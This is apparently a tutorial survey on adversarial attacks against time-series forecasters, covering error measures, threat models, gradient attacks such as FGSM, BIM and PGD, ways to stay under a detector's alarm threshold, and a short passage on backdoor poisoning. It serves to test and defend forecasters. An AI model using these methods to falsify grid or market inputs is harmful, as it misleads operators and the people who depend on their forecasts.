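# Adversarial attacks on time-series regression models: how they are generated in real time, and how to test and defend a forecaster

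## Forecasting models and the small input changes that mislead them

A time-series regression model, or forecaster, predicts one or more future values from recent measurements. Grid operators use forecasters to decide how much electricity to generate, and traders use them to decide what to buy. An adversarial attack on a forecaster is a small, deliberate change to its input measurements, chosen to cause a large prediction error. The attacker computes the change from knowledge of the model, or a good guess about it, so the change can do much more damage than sensor noise of the same size, which arises without regard to how the model will respond. Researchers build such attacks mainly to find out how fragile a forecaster is and to compare defences.

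### A forecaster and its errors

One public dataset records a household's power draw every minute for almost four years, with just over two million readings. Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on this dataset to predict the next minute's value. Their paper, *INTARG*, presents an attack that is timed according to the forecaster's apparent confidence.

A forecaster's look-back window is the stretch of recent readings it takes as input, and its horizon is the number of future steps it predicts. Suppose the window holds 60 one-minute readings and the horizon is one step. At 18:00 the forecaster receives the readings from 17:01 to 18:00 and predicts the reading for 18:01. A minute later the window drops the oldest reading and adds the newest, so each reading appears in 60 successive windows.

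Three error measures recur throughout the literature. They all start from the gap between forecast and true value:

| Minute | True value (kW) | Forecast (kW) | Error | Absolute error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18:01 | 1.0 | 1.1 | +0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 18:02 | 1.2 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 18:03 | 3.0 | 2.4 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average of the fifth column, 0.3 kW. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the last column, 0.41 / 3, or about 0.137 kW². Squared kilowatts are hard to interpret, so most studies report the square root of the MSE, the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is about 0.37 kW here.

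Squaring gives large errors extra weight, which matters when comparing attacks. Errors of 0, 0 and 0.9 kW would leave the MAE at 0.3 but lift the RMSE to 0.52. An attack that ruins one forecast in three therefore looks worse by RMSE than one that spreads the same total error evenly, so a tester should decide beforehand which would harm the operator more. Both measures mean little without the clean error, which is the forecaster's error on unaltered inputs.

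### The perturbation as an optimisation problem

Write *f* for the forecaster, *x* for the readings in the window, *y* for the true value that follows, and δ for the perturbation, a list of 60 numbers that the attacker adds to the 60 readings. Let ℒ be a measure of error such as the MSE. The attacker's problem, in the form that Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, give it, is:

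maximise ℒ( *f*(*x* + δ), *y* ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) point out in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* that the attack reverses the training process. It adjusts the data to increase the error while keeping the model's parameters fixed, whereas training adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on fixed data.

A toy forecaster that uses only three readings shows why small changes can add up. It takes 1.5 times the latest reading, subtracts 0.8 times the one before, and adds 0.3 times the one before that. Readings of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 kW, oldest first, give a forecast of 1.59 kW. If each reading can move by at most 0.1 kW, raising all three by that amount lifts the forecast by only 0.10 kW, because the negative weight cancels part of the effect. Raising the first and last by 0.1 kW and lowering the middle one by the same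 amount lifts it by 0.26 kW, because every change then pushes the forecast up. Random noise would seldom produce this pattern, and even more rarely over a window of 60 readings. A neural network has no fixed weights of this sort, but close to any given input it behaves roughly as if it did, and gradient methods exploit this.

The budget ε limits the size of δ, as measured by a chosen norm. Su and colleagues describe the ℓ∞ norm as the most common choice. It is the largest absolute change to any single reading, so an attacker with a budget of 0.1 kW can change every reading in the window by up to 0.1 kW. The ℓ0 norm (strictly speaking not a norm) is the number of readings changed, regardless of how much each changes. In the toy example, an attacker who may change only one reading, again by at most 0.1 kW, should choose the latest, which shifts the forecast by 0.15 kW. *Perturbation Analysis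 of Learning Algorithms* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018) combines the two limits, allowing changes of bounded size within a single small group of inputs.

These limits stand in for the requirement that the perturbation be imperceptible. Balda and colleagues replace that requirement with a bound on a norm because an optimiser can work with a norm. Chen and colleagues likewise treat the choice of norm as a way to express which detection algorithm the attacker hopes to evade. But a norm bound measures imperceptibility only roughly. Researchers usually rescale the inputs first, often so that the smallest reading becomes 0 and the largest 1. In a home whose load ranges from 0 to 8 kW, a budget of 0.05 on that scale permits a change of 0.4 kW, which would pass unnoticed while the oven is on but could double the reading at three in the morning.

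In *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression*, Mode and Hoque (2020) attacked three kinds of neural network with a budget of 0.2, using hourly averages of the same household dataset. Under the stronger of their two attacks, one network's forecast fell from 2.10 to 0.37 kW for one hour and rose from 4.51 to 6.94 kW for another. Such striking hours are a poor guide to the average harm. Over the whole test period, the RMSE of that network rose by 25.9%, and that of the other two by 22.9% and 21.7%.

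### What the attacker wants and knows

The problem above is an untargeted attack, in which the attacker accepts any large error. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a value or a curve, say a flat 0.5 kW all evening, and looks for the perturbation that brings the forecast as close to it as possible. Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, add a semi-targeted class between the two, in which the attacker maximises error while keeping the forecast inside chosen bounds. An attacker might accept these bounds because an unrestrained attack may produce a forecast so implausible that the operator discards it. The semi-targeted class also includes attacks that push the forecast either as high or as low as possible.

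Attacks also differ in how much the attacker must know. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one made with full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture and training data. Access to the parameters matters most for computing a perturbation, because they determine how the forecast responds to each reading. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and can at most submit inputs and observe the forecasts. White-box access is a strong assumption, but NIST justifies it as a way to test a system against the worst case. A forecaster that withstands a well-executed white-box attack is at less risk from an outsider, but one that fails might still be hard to attack in practice.

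### Why a wrong number differs from a wrong label

Most of the theory of adversarial attacks was developed for classifiers, which assign an input to one of a fixed set of classes. An attack on a classifier succeeds when it changes the assigned class, for example when a picture of a stop sign is no longer labelled "stop sign", so the attacker can look for the smallest perturbation that carries the input across the boundary between classes. Balda and colleagues write, "There is no natural margin in regression tasks." Any change to a forecaster's input window will probably move the forecast a little, and the model has no built-in threshold for how large a shift counts as a successful attack.

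Researchers have worked around this in several ways. *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models* (Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues, 2020) replaces the classifier's condition that the output equal the target with a distance between the two, which the attack minimizes within the perturbation budget. Other papers set a threshold. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020), which studies regression from images, counts a perturbation as adversarial if it moves the output by at least a preset amount. *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* (2019), which studies models that read brain signals, sets a minimum overshoot above the true value and searches for the smallest perturbation that achieves it. It calls this a target attack, though it would be semi-targeted by the definition of Heinrich and colleagues. A success rate computed in either way depends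 on the threshold, which should be chosen for the application, because an error of 0.3 kW may be harmless to a billing estimate but serious for a battery controller.

Without a natural threshold between success and failure, an attack's harm is a matter of degree and tends to grow with the budget. *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019) describes an attack that altered the temperatures fed to a forecaster of Swiss electricity demand. Changes of at most 1 °F moved the forecast by more than 500 megawatts at some time steps, and changes of up to 5 °F produced errors above 1,200 megawatts.

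A defender also cannot require the forecast to stay the same whenever the input changes slightly. Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, observe that a classifier's label should not change under a small perturbation, and that several provable defences depend on this. A regression output, however, has to change with its input. If the household's draw really rose by 0.1 kW in the last minute, a good forecast should reflect that. The defender therefore wants a model that responds to real changes by the right amount, which is harder to specify than a model that ignores small changes.

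The attacker's problem includes the true value *y*, but in forecasting *y* still lies in the future at the moment of attack. In the toy example, the clean forecast was 1.59 kW and the upward perturbation raised it to 1.85 kW. If the household then draws 1.85 kW, the attacker has turned an error of 0.26 kW into a perfect forecast. A downward perturbation with the same budget would have doubled the error to 0.52 kW. A researcher working with recorded data knows *y* and can choose the better direction every time, so the results of such an attack are best read as an upper bound on what anyone could do to a live system. Balda and colleagues suggest assuming that the model is accurate and using its clean forecast in place of *y*. The attacker can then still push the forecast far from its clean value, but in the toy example both directions become equally good, and the attacker has to guess between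 them.

The formula also assumes that the perturbation does not change *y*. Nguyen and Raff make this assumption for simplicity and concede that it is not strictly true in their setting, where changing the description of a house might mean describing a different house with a different price. The assumption is safer for a falsified meter reading, because editing the record of the last hour does not change how much electricity people use. It is less safe where people act on the forecast and so change what happens next, as they may in a market.

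### Altered inputs and altered training data

The attacks described so far change the input to a trained model and leave the model itself unchanged. NIST calls these evasion attacks and separates them from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model or its data during training. A defender therefore protects the live feed of measurements against evasion and the training archive against poisoning. A backdoor is a form of poisoning in which the attacker plants examples in the training series so that the forecaster behaves normally until a particular pattern appears in its input, and then predicts a future the attacker chose. *The Target Betrays the Trigger* (Obioma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence, SafeTime, which looks for planted futures that recur suspiciously often and replaces them before training. Across five datasets and four published attacks, it cut the planted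 pattern's effect on attack success from as much as 0.998 to at most 0.096.

### From images to live data

NIST traces the earliest evasion attacks to 1988 and to work on spam filters in 2004. The field grew quickly after 2013, when Szegedy's and Biggio's groups independently showed how to compute misleading inputs by optimisation, and most later tests used images. In 2019, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, by Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, applied two image attacks to time-series classifiers on 85 datasets, reducing one network's accuracy by an average of 43.2% and 56.89%. Chen and colleagues attacked forecasters of electricity demand the same year. In 2020, Dang-Nhu and colleagues attacked forecasters that output probabilities, and Mode and Hoque tested attacks on forecasts of household power and stock prices. Much of this early work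 altered each window of readings independently. Su and colleagues objected in February 2026 that neighbouring windows share most of their readings, so an attacker cannot give the same reading different false values in different windows. Two months later, Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues set their attack in a live stream, where the attacker has only a limited stretch of recent data and must act as each reading arrives.

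## Stating what the attacker knows, can change and wants

Test results mean little until the tester writes down what kind of attacker the test imitates, a description security researchers call a threat model. For a live forecaster, it covers five choices, best made in this order: what the attacker knows, which values the attacker can change, when the attacker can change them, what the attacker wants, and what would reveal the attack. For the household forecaster with its 60-reading window, the tester might write that the attacker has a copy of the model, can falsify the newest meter reading but no earlier one, must act before the next reading arrives, wants the evening forecasts to come out too low, and fails if a reported reading differs from its forecast by more than 1.5 kW. Changing any of these assumptions can considerably change the measured harm.

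### Two senses of "informed"

An attacker's knowledge can include the model's parameters, the data they can read, any detector that checks the inputs, and the threshold at which that detector raises an alarm. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) assumes the attacker knows all of this, in order to defend against the worst case. *On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters* (Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil) assumes an attacker who knows much less. This attacker watches a mobile cell's traffic in real time but has only black-box access to the forecaster.

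White-box access less often implies theft or an insider now that operators can use large, publicly available pretrained forecasters without retraining them. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) studies attacks on energy forecasters, including TimesFM, whose parameters Google has published. If an operator runs TimesFM without retraining it, an attacker can download the same model.

"Informed" in INTARG's full title, *Informed Real-Time Adversarial Attack Generation*, can mean that the attacker knows the model's parameters, and so can compute which way to push each reading. It can also mean that the attacker uses the model's outputs to choose when to act. INTARG uses the width of the prediction interval, a range meant to contain the true future value with a stated probability. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues assume the attacker has both kinds of information, but neither implies the other. The baseline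 attack in their experiments uses the parameters but not the intervals. An operator who publishes intervals alongside forecasts gives outsiders a timing signal without revealing any parameters. The attacker in Miermont and colleagues also makes limited use of outputs for timing, leaving the newest value unchanged if neither raising nor lowering it would increase the estimated error.

### Values within reach

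Many forecasters combine several kinds of measurement, which may reach the model by different routes. For example, a utility's own meters supply the load, while a weather service supplies the temperature. A threat model should therefore name each variable the attacker can alter.

It should also specify how the size limit scales. Su and colleagues let each value change by at most 10% of itself. A household reading of 0.3 kW at night could then move by 0.03 kW, and an evening reading of 6 kW by 0.6 kW, whereas a fixed budget allows the same change at both times. The percentage rule also forbids any change to a reading of zero, such as solar output after dark. Physical limits can restrict changes further. Traffic cannot be negative, so Miermont and colleagues cut off downward changes at the lowest possible value, which makes some of their perturbations smaller than the budget allows.

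Software usually averages, rescales or otherwise processes measurements before a model receives them, so an attack computed on the processed numbers may not match any signal a sensor could produce. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026), a study of a classifier used with particle-accelerator equipment, therefore reports two robustness figures. The first comes directly from the attack software. For the second, the researchers rebuild each altered input as a signal and count it only if the threat model permits that signal. People testing forecasters could use the same check.

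### Three temporal limits

Miermont and colleagues set out three limits on any attack against a live forecaster. Each row of the timeline below is one forecast. The window is shortened to four readings, and the attacker acts at 18:04.

| Forecast made at | 18:01 | 18:02 | 18:03 | 18:04 | 18:05 | 18:06 | 18:07 | 18:08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18:04 | fixed | fixed | fixed | **open** | target | | | |
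| 18:05 | | fixed | fixed | **open** | unknown | target | | |
| 18:06 | | | fixed | **open** | unknown | unknown | target | |
| 18:07 | | | | **open** | unknown | unknown | unknown | target |

**Overlapping windows.** The 18:04 reading enters four successive inputs, so a false value there affects four forecasts. An attack that treats each window separately would usually give that reading a different false value in each one. As Su and colleagues point out, the attacker would then have to alter the same reading repeatedly, which is easy to detect.

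The forecaster has already used the readings from 18:01 to 18:03, and the attacker can no longer change them. At any moment, the attacker can change only the reading that is arriving. An attacker who alters every reading as it arrives can still fill the whole window with false values, but has to choose each value before seeing later readings.

When the attacker falsifies the 18:04 reading, the readings from 18:05 onwards do not exist yet. Knowing them would help the attacker because they are the true values that determine whether pushing a forecast up or down does more harm. They are also the inputs that will sit beside the false reading in later windows. A clairvoyant attack is an idealised attack in which the attacker knows these future readings. *Online Evasion Attacks on Recurrent Models* (Joe, Shin and Hamm, 2022) uses it as an upper bound on what a real attacker could achieve.

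In a live stream, an attacker cannot keep raising the toy forecaster's output by as much as a window-by-window test would suggest, because consecutive windows share readings. The forecaster, from the previous section, has weights of 1.5, −0.8 and 0.3, from the latest reading back. If the attacker could change each reading by up to 0.1 kW and treat each window separately, every forecast could be raised by 0.26 kW. In a live stream, however, a reading raised at 18:04 becomes the middle reading at 18:05, where its negative weight lowers the forecast. Over a long run, the average increase in the forecasts equals the sum of the weights, 1.0, times the average change to the readings, so it cannot exceed 0.10 kW. The attacker can still shift each forecast by 0.26 kW by alternately raising and lowering readings, but the shifts then alternate between up and down too.

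The threat model must also settle whether the attacker sees the current reading before changing it. Gong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, assume not. They describe a trade-off between observing and acting: an attacker who starts at once can change every value but has seen none, while one who waits to the end has seen every value but can change none. In their formulation, the change *r* to a future value depends only on values already observed:

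*r*ₜ₊d₊₁ = *g*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ)

Here *g* is the attacker's rule and *d* is the delay, in time steps, caused by computing and delivering the change. Joe and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, who can see the current input and alter it before the model reads it. Miermont and colleagues assume the same, but justify it by explaining that each of their values is a total over several minutes, so the attacker can estimate the total and adjust it before the interval ends.

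### Recent data and computing time

The attacker also faces two practical limits. The first is how much history is available. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues work with a bounded buffer, a fixed-size store in which each new value replaces the oldest. It is larger than the look-back window and holds the recent days of data that they use to train the forecaster and calibrate its intervals. An attacker limited to such a buffer has less data for judging what is normal, since a week of August readings, for example, includes no winter evenings.

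They justify the limit on the grounds that archives are usually kept in secure systems and that an attacker working in real time has no time to collect a full history. This is somewhat at odds with white-box access, because someone who has obtained a private model may well have obtained its archive too. The two assumptions are more plausible together when the model is public but the data are private.

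The other limit is computing time. *ROOM* (2022), a study of attacks on image classifiers, adds a time budget to the usual requirements on success and perturbation size. By doing part of the work in advance, its method could alter 1,250 small images of digits per second, but only 16 of the larger ImageNet images.

To attack a forecaster in real time, an attacker must compute each change before the next reading arrives. Joe and colleagues needed about 0.05 seconds per step to attack a model of a building's electricity use, which received new data every 600 seconds. Their attack on a steering model took 0.25 seconds per step, about eight times as long as the 0.03 seconds between camera images. Computing time is therefore unlikely to protect a forecaster that receives meter readings every minute or hour, but it could matter for one that follows a market many times a second.

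### What the attacker wants, and when

An attacker on a live stream may care about when errors occur, as well as their direction or a target value. Joe and colleagues express this by giving each time step its own weight in the attacker's objective. In one version, the attacker seeks errors only within a chosen interval and tries to keep the outputs accurate outside it, perhaps because the operator is more watchful at other times. In another, the attacker seeks surprise, which they define as the gap between the largest error and the average error, reasoning that a sudden error leaves the victim little time to react. In their steering task, an attack designed for surprise produced about 2.09 times as much surprise as the ordinary attack.

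The attacker may also limit how often it acts. INTARG keeps the attack rate, the share of time steps at which the attacker intervenes, below 10%. The error measure is also part of the attacker's goal. Miermont and colleagues use the operator's own cost function, in which too little network capacity costs more than too much.

### A size budget or an alarm threshold

Anand and Pappas let the attacker make a perturbation of any size, provided it does not trigger the operator's detector more often than normal data would. The detector computes a score from the incoming values and earlier forecasts and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The operator sets that threshold based on how many false alarms are tolerable.

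The two limits can permit different attacks. The household detector raises an alarm when a reading is more than 1.5 kW from its forecast. At three in the morning, when the forecast and the true reading might both be 0.3 kW, an attacker could report 1.8 kW without setting off the alarm, but that change would exceed a size budget of 0.4 kW. In the evening, the forecast might be 3.0 kW and the true reading 4.3 kW. Adding 0.4 kW would then stay within the budget but set off the alarm, because the reported value would be 1.7 kW above the forecast.

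Anand and Pappas argue that real attackers want to avoid detection and have no reason to obey an arbitrary size limit. They add that a test with a fixed size budget can miss a serious weakness because it excludes attacks in which the input keeps growing. In some models, such an attack can build up a large error in the internal state while the detector's score stays low.

The size budget has the advantage that it needs no detector, and a tester can apply the same budget to many forecasters and compare the results. An alarm threshold applies only to one detector at one setting. In Anand and Pappas's experiments on electricity data, the attacks had an overall size of about 634 under a neural-network detector and about 236 under one that measured forecast error. The comparison is loose because the detectors had different false-alarm rates and protected separately retrained forecasters, but the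 permitted attack size clearly depends on the detector. An operator might also add a second detector, and *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) investigates whether TimesFM can serve as one for attacks designed to evade the first.

An operator who already runs a detector should test against the detector's threshold, since a real attacker would have to evade it. A size budget is better for comparing forecasters that have different detectors or none.

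### Six threat models compared

The table covers the main attack in each study. "Same change throughout" means that a reading has the same false value in every window that contains it.

| Study | Attacker's knowledge | Values changed | Limit on the attack | Same change throughout | Past fixed | Future unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode and Hoque | Parameters | Whole window | Size | No | No | No |
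| Joe and colleagues | Parameters, sample data | Current input | Size | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Su and colleagues | Parameters, or a surrogate model | Every value in the test series | 10% of each value | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues | Parameters, prediction intervals | Inputs at chosen steps | Size, attack rate | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Miermont and colleagues | Queries or a surrogate model, live data | Newest value | Size | Yes | Yes | In part |
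| Anand and Pappas | Forecaster, detector, threshold, past data | Whole window | Alarm threshold | No | No | No |

Joe and colleagues attack recurrent networks, which read one input at a time and carry a memory forward. A false value affects later predictions through that memory, so there are no separate windows that could contain conflicting values. Su and colleagues never revise a reading once they have altered it, but they compute the alterations from later windows and true future values. Miermont and colleagues design their attack to use estimates of future traffic, but in their experiments they simulate those estimates by adding random noise to the true values. The simulated errors average zero, so the attack might work less well with a real estimator that has the same typical error.

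Anand and Pappas define the attack as a single signal added to the stream, which would give overlapping windows the same altered values where they overlap. However, their algorithm alters each window separately and uses the true values that follow it.

INTARG is the hardest to classify. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues apply standard gradient attacks at selected steps of a live stream, but they do not specify whether a reading keeps its false value in later windows, or what replaces the unknown future value when the attacker computes the gradient. If each attack alters the whole window, most of the readings it changes have already been used in earlier forecasts, many with their original values. Anyone reproducing INTARG has to settle these points first, and their choices could affect how much harm the attack does.

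### Who could change the inputs

An attacker can falsify the record of a measurement, which requires access to the data on its way to the model, or change the measured quantity itself. Changing the quantity may not require that access, but it takes resources and can alter the value being forecast.

Any household can change its own electricity load by switching appliances on or off. That could distort a forecast for a single home, but it would barely change the total for a city. Weather data are a more plausible weak point for a large utility because they come from outside it. The Swiss study described earlier moved the national demand forecast by hundreds of megawatts by altering only temperature data.

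In finance, Gong and colleagues note that an attacker cannot rewrite past market data and can only influence future conditions, for example through market manipulation. Such trades cost money and move the real price, so the forecast and the true value may shift together. Mode and Hoque assumed an attacker with far more control. Their share-price models took 60 days of prices and trading volumes, and the stronger of their two attacks, which could alter that whole history, raised the RMSE by 27.2% to 35.2%. Because the history is public, only someone who controlled the victim's own copy could alter it this way. The result measures how sensitive the models are, but it is a poor guide to what another trader could achieve.

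Outsiders can alter a forecaster's inputs more easily in mobile networks, because ordinary customers generate the traffic it measures. Miermont and colleagues assume that an attacker can add traffic with connected devices but can reduce it only by disconnecting devices that would otherwise have been transmitting, so lowering the total takes preparation. Their forecasters predict the capacity needed in individual cells, and one cell's traffic is easier to influence than a whole network's. Their larger perturbations, at 10% or 20% of peak traffic, would still require a lot of equipment in a busy city centre.

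Outsiders have the least influence in industrial control, since the inputs come from a plant's own sensors. In *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues measure the attacker's reach by the number of sensors controlled and assume the attacker cannot change data already sent. A test in this setting mainly represents an insider, or an intruder who already has access to the plant's data, and its description should include how many sensors that person controls.

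## Computing a perturbation from the model's gradient

An attacker with white-box access can calculate how the forecast would respond to a small change in each reading. These responses, one per reading, form the gradient of the forecast, written ∇*f*(*x*). If the entry for the 17:45 reading is 0.2, raising that reading by 0.01 kW raises the forecast by about 0.002 kW. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all 60 entries together in roughly the time it takes to make a few forecasts. Gradients take up most of the computing time in the attacks below, so counting them gives a fair idea of how long each attack takes.

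### One full-sized step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) to attack image classifiers. Applied to a forecaster, the formula is:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓℒ(*f*(*x*), *y*))

Here ∇ₓℒ is the gradient of the error measure, not of the forecast. FGSM computes this gradient once and uses only the sign of each entry. It raises a reading by ε if an increase would make the error larger and lowers it by ε if a decrease would. The sizes of the entries don't matter because the ℓ∞ budget limits each reading separately, so even a reading with a weak effect is worth moving by the full ε.

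For a linear model, FGSM does the most damage possible within the budget. It shifts the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Random changes mostly cancel out. If each of 60 readings has a weight of the same size, FGSM shifts the forecast about 7.7 times (√60) as far as randomly raising or lowering each reading by ε typically would. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same step to work on them, but this approximation gets worse as ε grows.

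### The future value supplies only a direction

For a forecaster that predicts one step ahead, with squared error as the measure, the gradient has a simple form:

∇ₓℒ = 2(*f*(*x*) − *y*) ∇*f*(*x*)

The term in brackets is a single number, the clean error. It multiplies every entry of ∇*f*(*x*) by the same amount, and FGSM then discards the size:

sign(∇ₓℒ) = sign(*f*(*x*) − *y*) · sign(∇*f*(*x*))

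The attacker can compute sign(∇*f*(*x*)) from the model and the current window. The future value *y* affects only the other factor, which is +1 if the forecast is too high and −1 if it is too low. So an attacker who doesn't know *y* lacks only one bit of information per forecast, whether to push it up or down. Absolute error gives the same perturbation, since its gradient is also that factor times ∇*f*(*x*).

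For a longer horizon, Su and colleagues average the squared error over all the predicted steps, so the gradient is a sum of each step's ∇*f* multiplied by that step's error. Steps with larger errors count for more, so the attacker would need to know the sizes of the future errors as well as their signs.

A linear forecaster with four inputs shows how much the direction matters. Its weights, from the latest reading to the oldest, are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1. The readings are on a scale from 0 to 1, the budget is 0.05, and the true value turns out to be 0.417.

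| | Oldest | | | Latest | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | | |
| Clean readings | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.437 | +0.020 |
| Pushed up | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.492 | +0.075 |
| Pushed down | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.382 | −0.035 |

The absolute values of the weights add up to 1.1, so the largest possible shift is 1.1 × 0.05 = 0.055. The clean forecast is already too high, so pushing it up increases the error from 0.020 to 0.075. Pushing it down carries it past the true value and leaves an absolute error of 0.035. Even the wrong direction increases the error here, because the shift is more than twice the clean error.

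In general, a shift of size *s* in the wrong direction changes an error of size *e* to |*e* − *s*|, which is smaller than *e* whenever *s* is less than 2*e*. In the example, a shift in the wrong direction would therefore improve the forecast if the clean error were above 0.0275. A poor forecaster is harder to attack blindly than a good one because a wrong guess about the direction more often reduces its error.

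If an attacker chooses the direction of the shift by coin toss, the squared error is either (*e* + *s*)² or (*e* − *s*)². These average *e*² + *s*², so the expected squared error always rises. The expected absolute error is the larger of *e* and *s*, so it rises only if the shift exceeds the clean error. A tester who reports only the MAE could therefore conclude that the attack was harmless even though it increased the RMSE.

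### When the model's own forecast replaces the truth

If the clean forecast stands in for *y*, as Balda and colleagues suggest, the error measure becomes (*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*))², and its gradient is:

2(*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)) ∇*f*(*x*′)

At the start, *x*′ equals *x*, so the bracket and every entry of the gradient are zero. FGSM therefore returns the readings unchanged, and an attack that repeats the step never moves away from *x*. A tester who makes this mistake will conclude that the forecaster is perfectly robust even if it is vulnerable.

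Starting from a random point within the budget solves the problem. The random start moves the forecast slightly up or down, and the attack then pushes it further in the same direction, so chance decides the direction. The attacker can instead choose the direction by maximising *f*(*x*′) to raise the forecast or −*f*(*x*′) to lower it. The gradients of these objectives do not vanish at the start. Su and colleagues describe an attack that uses this objective and a trained classifier to predict the better direction.

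An attacker can also try both directions and keep the one that moves the forecast further. With FGSM this takes one gradient and two extra forecasts, because the downward perturbation is the upward one with its sign reversed. Repeated-step attacks need two full runs. For a linear forecaster the two shifts are equal in size, so comparing them doesn't help choose a direction. A neural network may respond more strongly in one direction, but the larger shift does not necessarily produce the larger error, which still depends on *y*. A tester who uses recorded values of *y* to pick the direction should label the result clairvoyant.

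### Several smaller steps

FGSM measures the gradient once, at the clean readings, and then moves as far as the budget allows. A neural network's gradient may have changed by the time the readings get there. The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, takes steps of a smaller size α and measures the gradient again after each:

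*x*ₖ₊₁ = clip(*x*ₖ + α · sign(∇ₓℒ(*f*(*x*ₖ), *y*)))

If a reading has moved more than ε from its clean value, the clip operation moves it back to the edge of the allowed range. With *T* steps, BIM computes *T* gradients. Kurakin and colleagues chose *T* by a rule of thumb that let pixels reach the edge without making the experiments too slow. If α equals ε/*T*, as in the version in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025), the steps cannot add up to more than ε, so clipping changes nothing.

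BIM has no advantage over FGSM on a linear one-step forecaster. The gradient of the forecast is the same everywhere, so BIM ends at the perturbation that FGSM finds in one step. On a neural network, BIM's gain over FGSM depends on how much the gradient changes within the perturbation budget.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is BIM from a random starting point, usually with several restarts. *R* starts of *T* steps require *R* × *T* gradients, and the attacker keeps the best result. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports that runs from 100,000 random starts around individual images ended with very similar losses. The paper took this as evidence that PGD finds nearly the worst perturbation that any gradient-based attack could. PGD remains the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

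Losses from different random starts may not agree as closely in one-step regression. In the four-reading example, a random start can lower the forecast by more than 0.02, which turns the clean error of +0.020 negative. PGD then keeps lowering the forecast, even with the true *y*, and stops at an error of −0.035, less than half the size of the +0.075 it could have reached by raising the forecast. If each starting change is drawn uniformly from the allowed range, this happens in about one run in six. Using several restarts, or making the clean window one of the starts, remedies this with little extra computation.

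Two further variants add momentum, a running total of past gradients that smooths the path of the attack. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, call theirs the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM):

*g*ₖ₊₁ = μ*g*ₖ + ∇ₓℒ(*x*ₖ) / ‖∇ₓℒ(*x*ₖ)‖₁

*x*ₖ₊₁ = clip(*x*ₖ + α · sign(*g*ₖ₊₁))

The total *g* starts at zero, and the decay factor μ determines how much of it carries over to the next step. With μ = 0, the method reduces to BIM. Dividing each gradient by the sum of the absolute values of its entries, ‖∇ₓℒ‖₁, prevents one very large gradient from dominating the total. In one-step regression, this also cancels the magnitude of *f*(*x*) − *y*, so here too the future value affects only the gradient's direction.

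*Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (Lin, Song and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Nesterov variant, NI-FGSM. It computes the gradient at *x*ₖ + αμ*g*ₖ, roughly where momentum is about to move the readings, instead of at *x*ₖ. If the error would start to fall there, the attack can correct its direction one step earlier.

| Method | Starting point | What sets the direction of a step | Gradients |
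|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Clean window | Gradient at the clean window | 1 |
| BIM | Clean window | Gradient at the current point | *T* |
| PGD | Random point | Gradient at the current point | *R* × *T* |
| MI-FGSM | Clean window | Running total of gradients | *T* |
| NI-FGSM | Clean window | Running total, with each gradient taken ahead of the current point | *T* |

Momentum mainly helps against models other than the one the attacker used to compute the perturbation. Dong and colleagues attacked an image classifier with BIM and MI-FGSM, and both succeeded every time. When they gave the same altered images to a second classifier, BIM's success rate was 22.8% and MI-FGSM's was 48.8%. *Targeted Manipulation* (Luszczynski, 2025) found no benefit from momentum against a share-price forecaster whose parameters the attacker knows. BIM raised the forecaster's MAE from 2.15 to 3.38, and MI-FGSM raised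 it to 3.37.

### The first comparison on forecasters

In 2020, Mode and Hoque applied FGSM and BIM to forecasting, in what they describe as the first study of attacks on deep-learning regression with several input series. They attacked a convolutional network (CNN), which slides small filters along the input window, and two recurrent networks, the long short-term memory (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU). The household models predicted the next hour's power from 14 hours of seven electrical measurements. Mode and Hoque trained these models on the first three years of data and attacked them on the last year. The share-price models predicted Google's next opening price.

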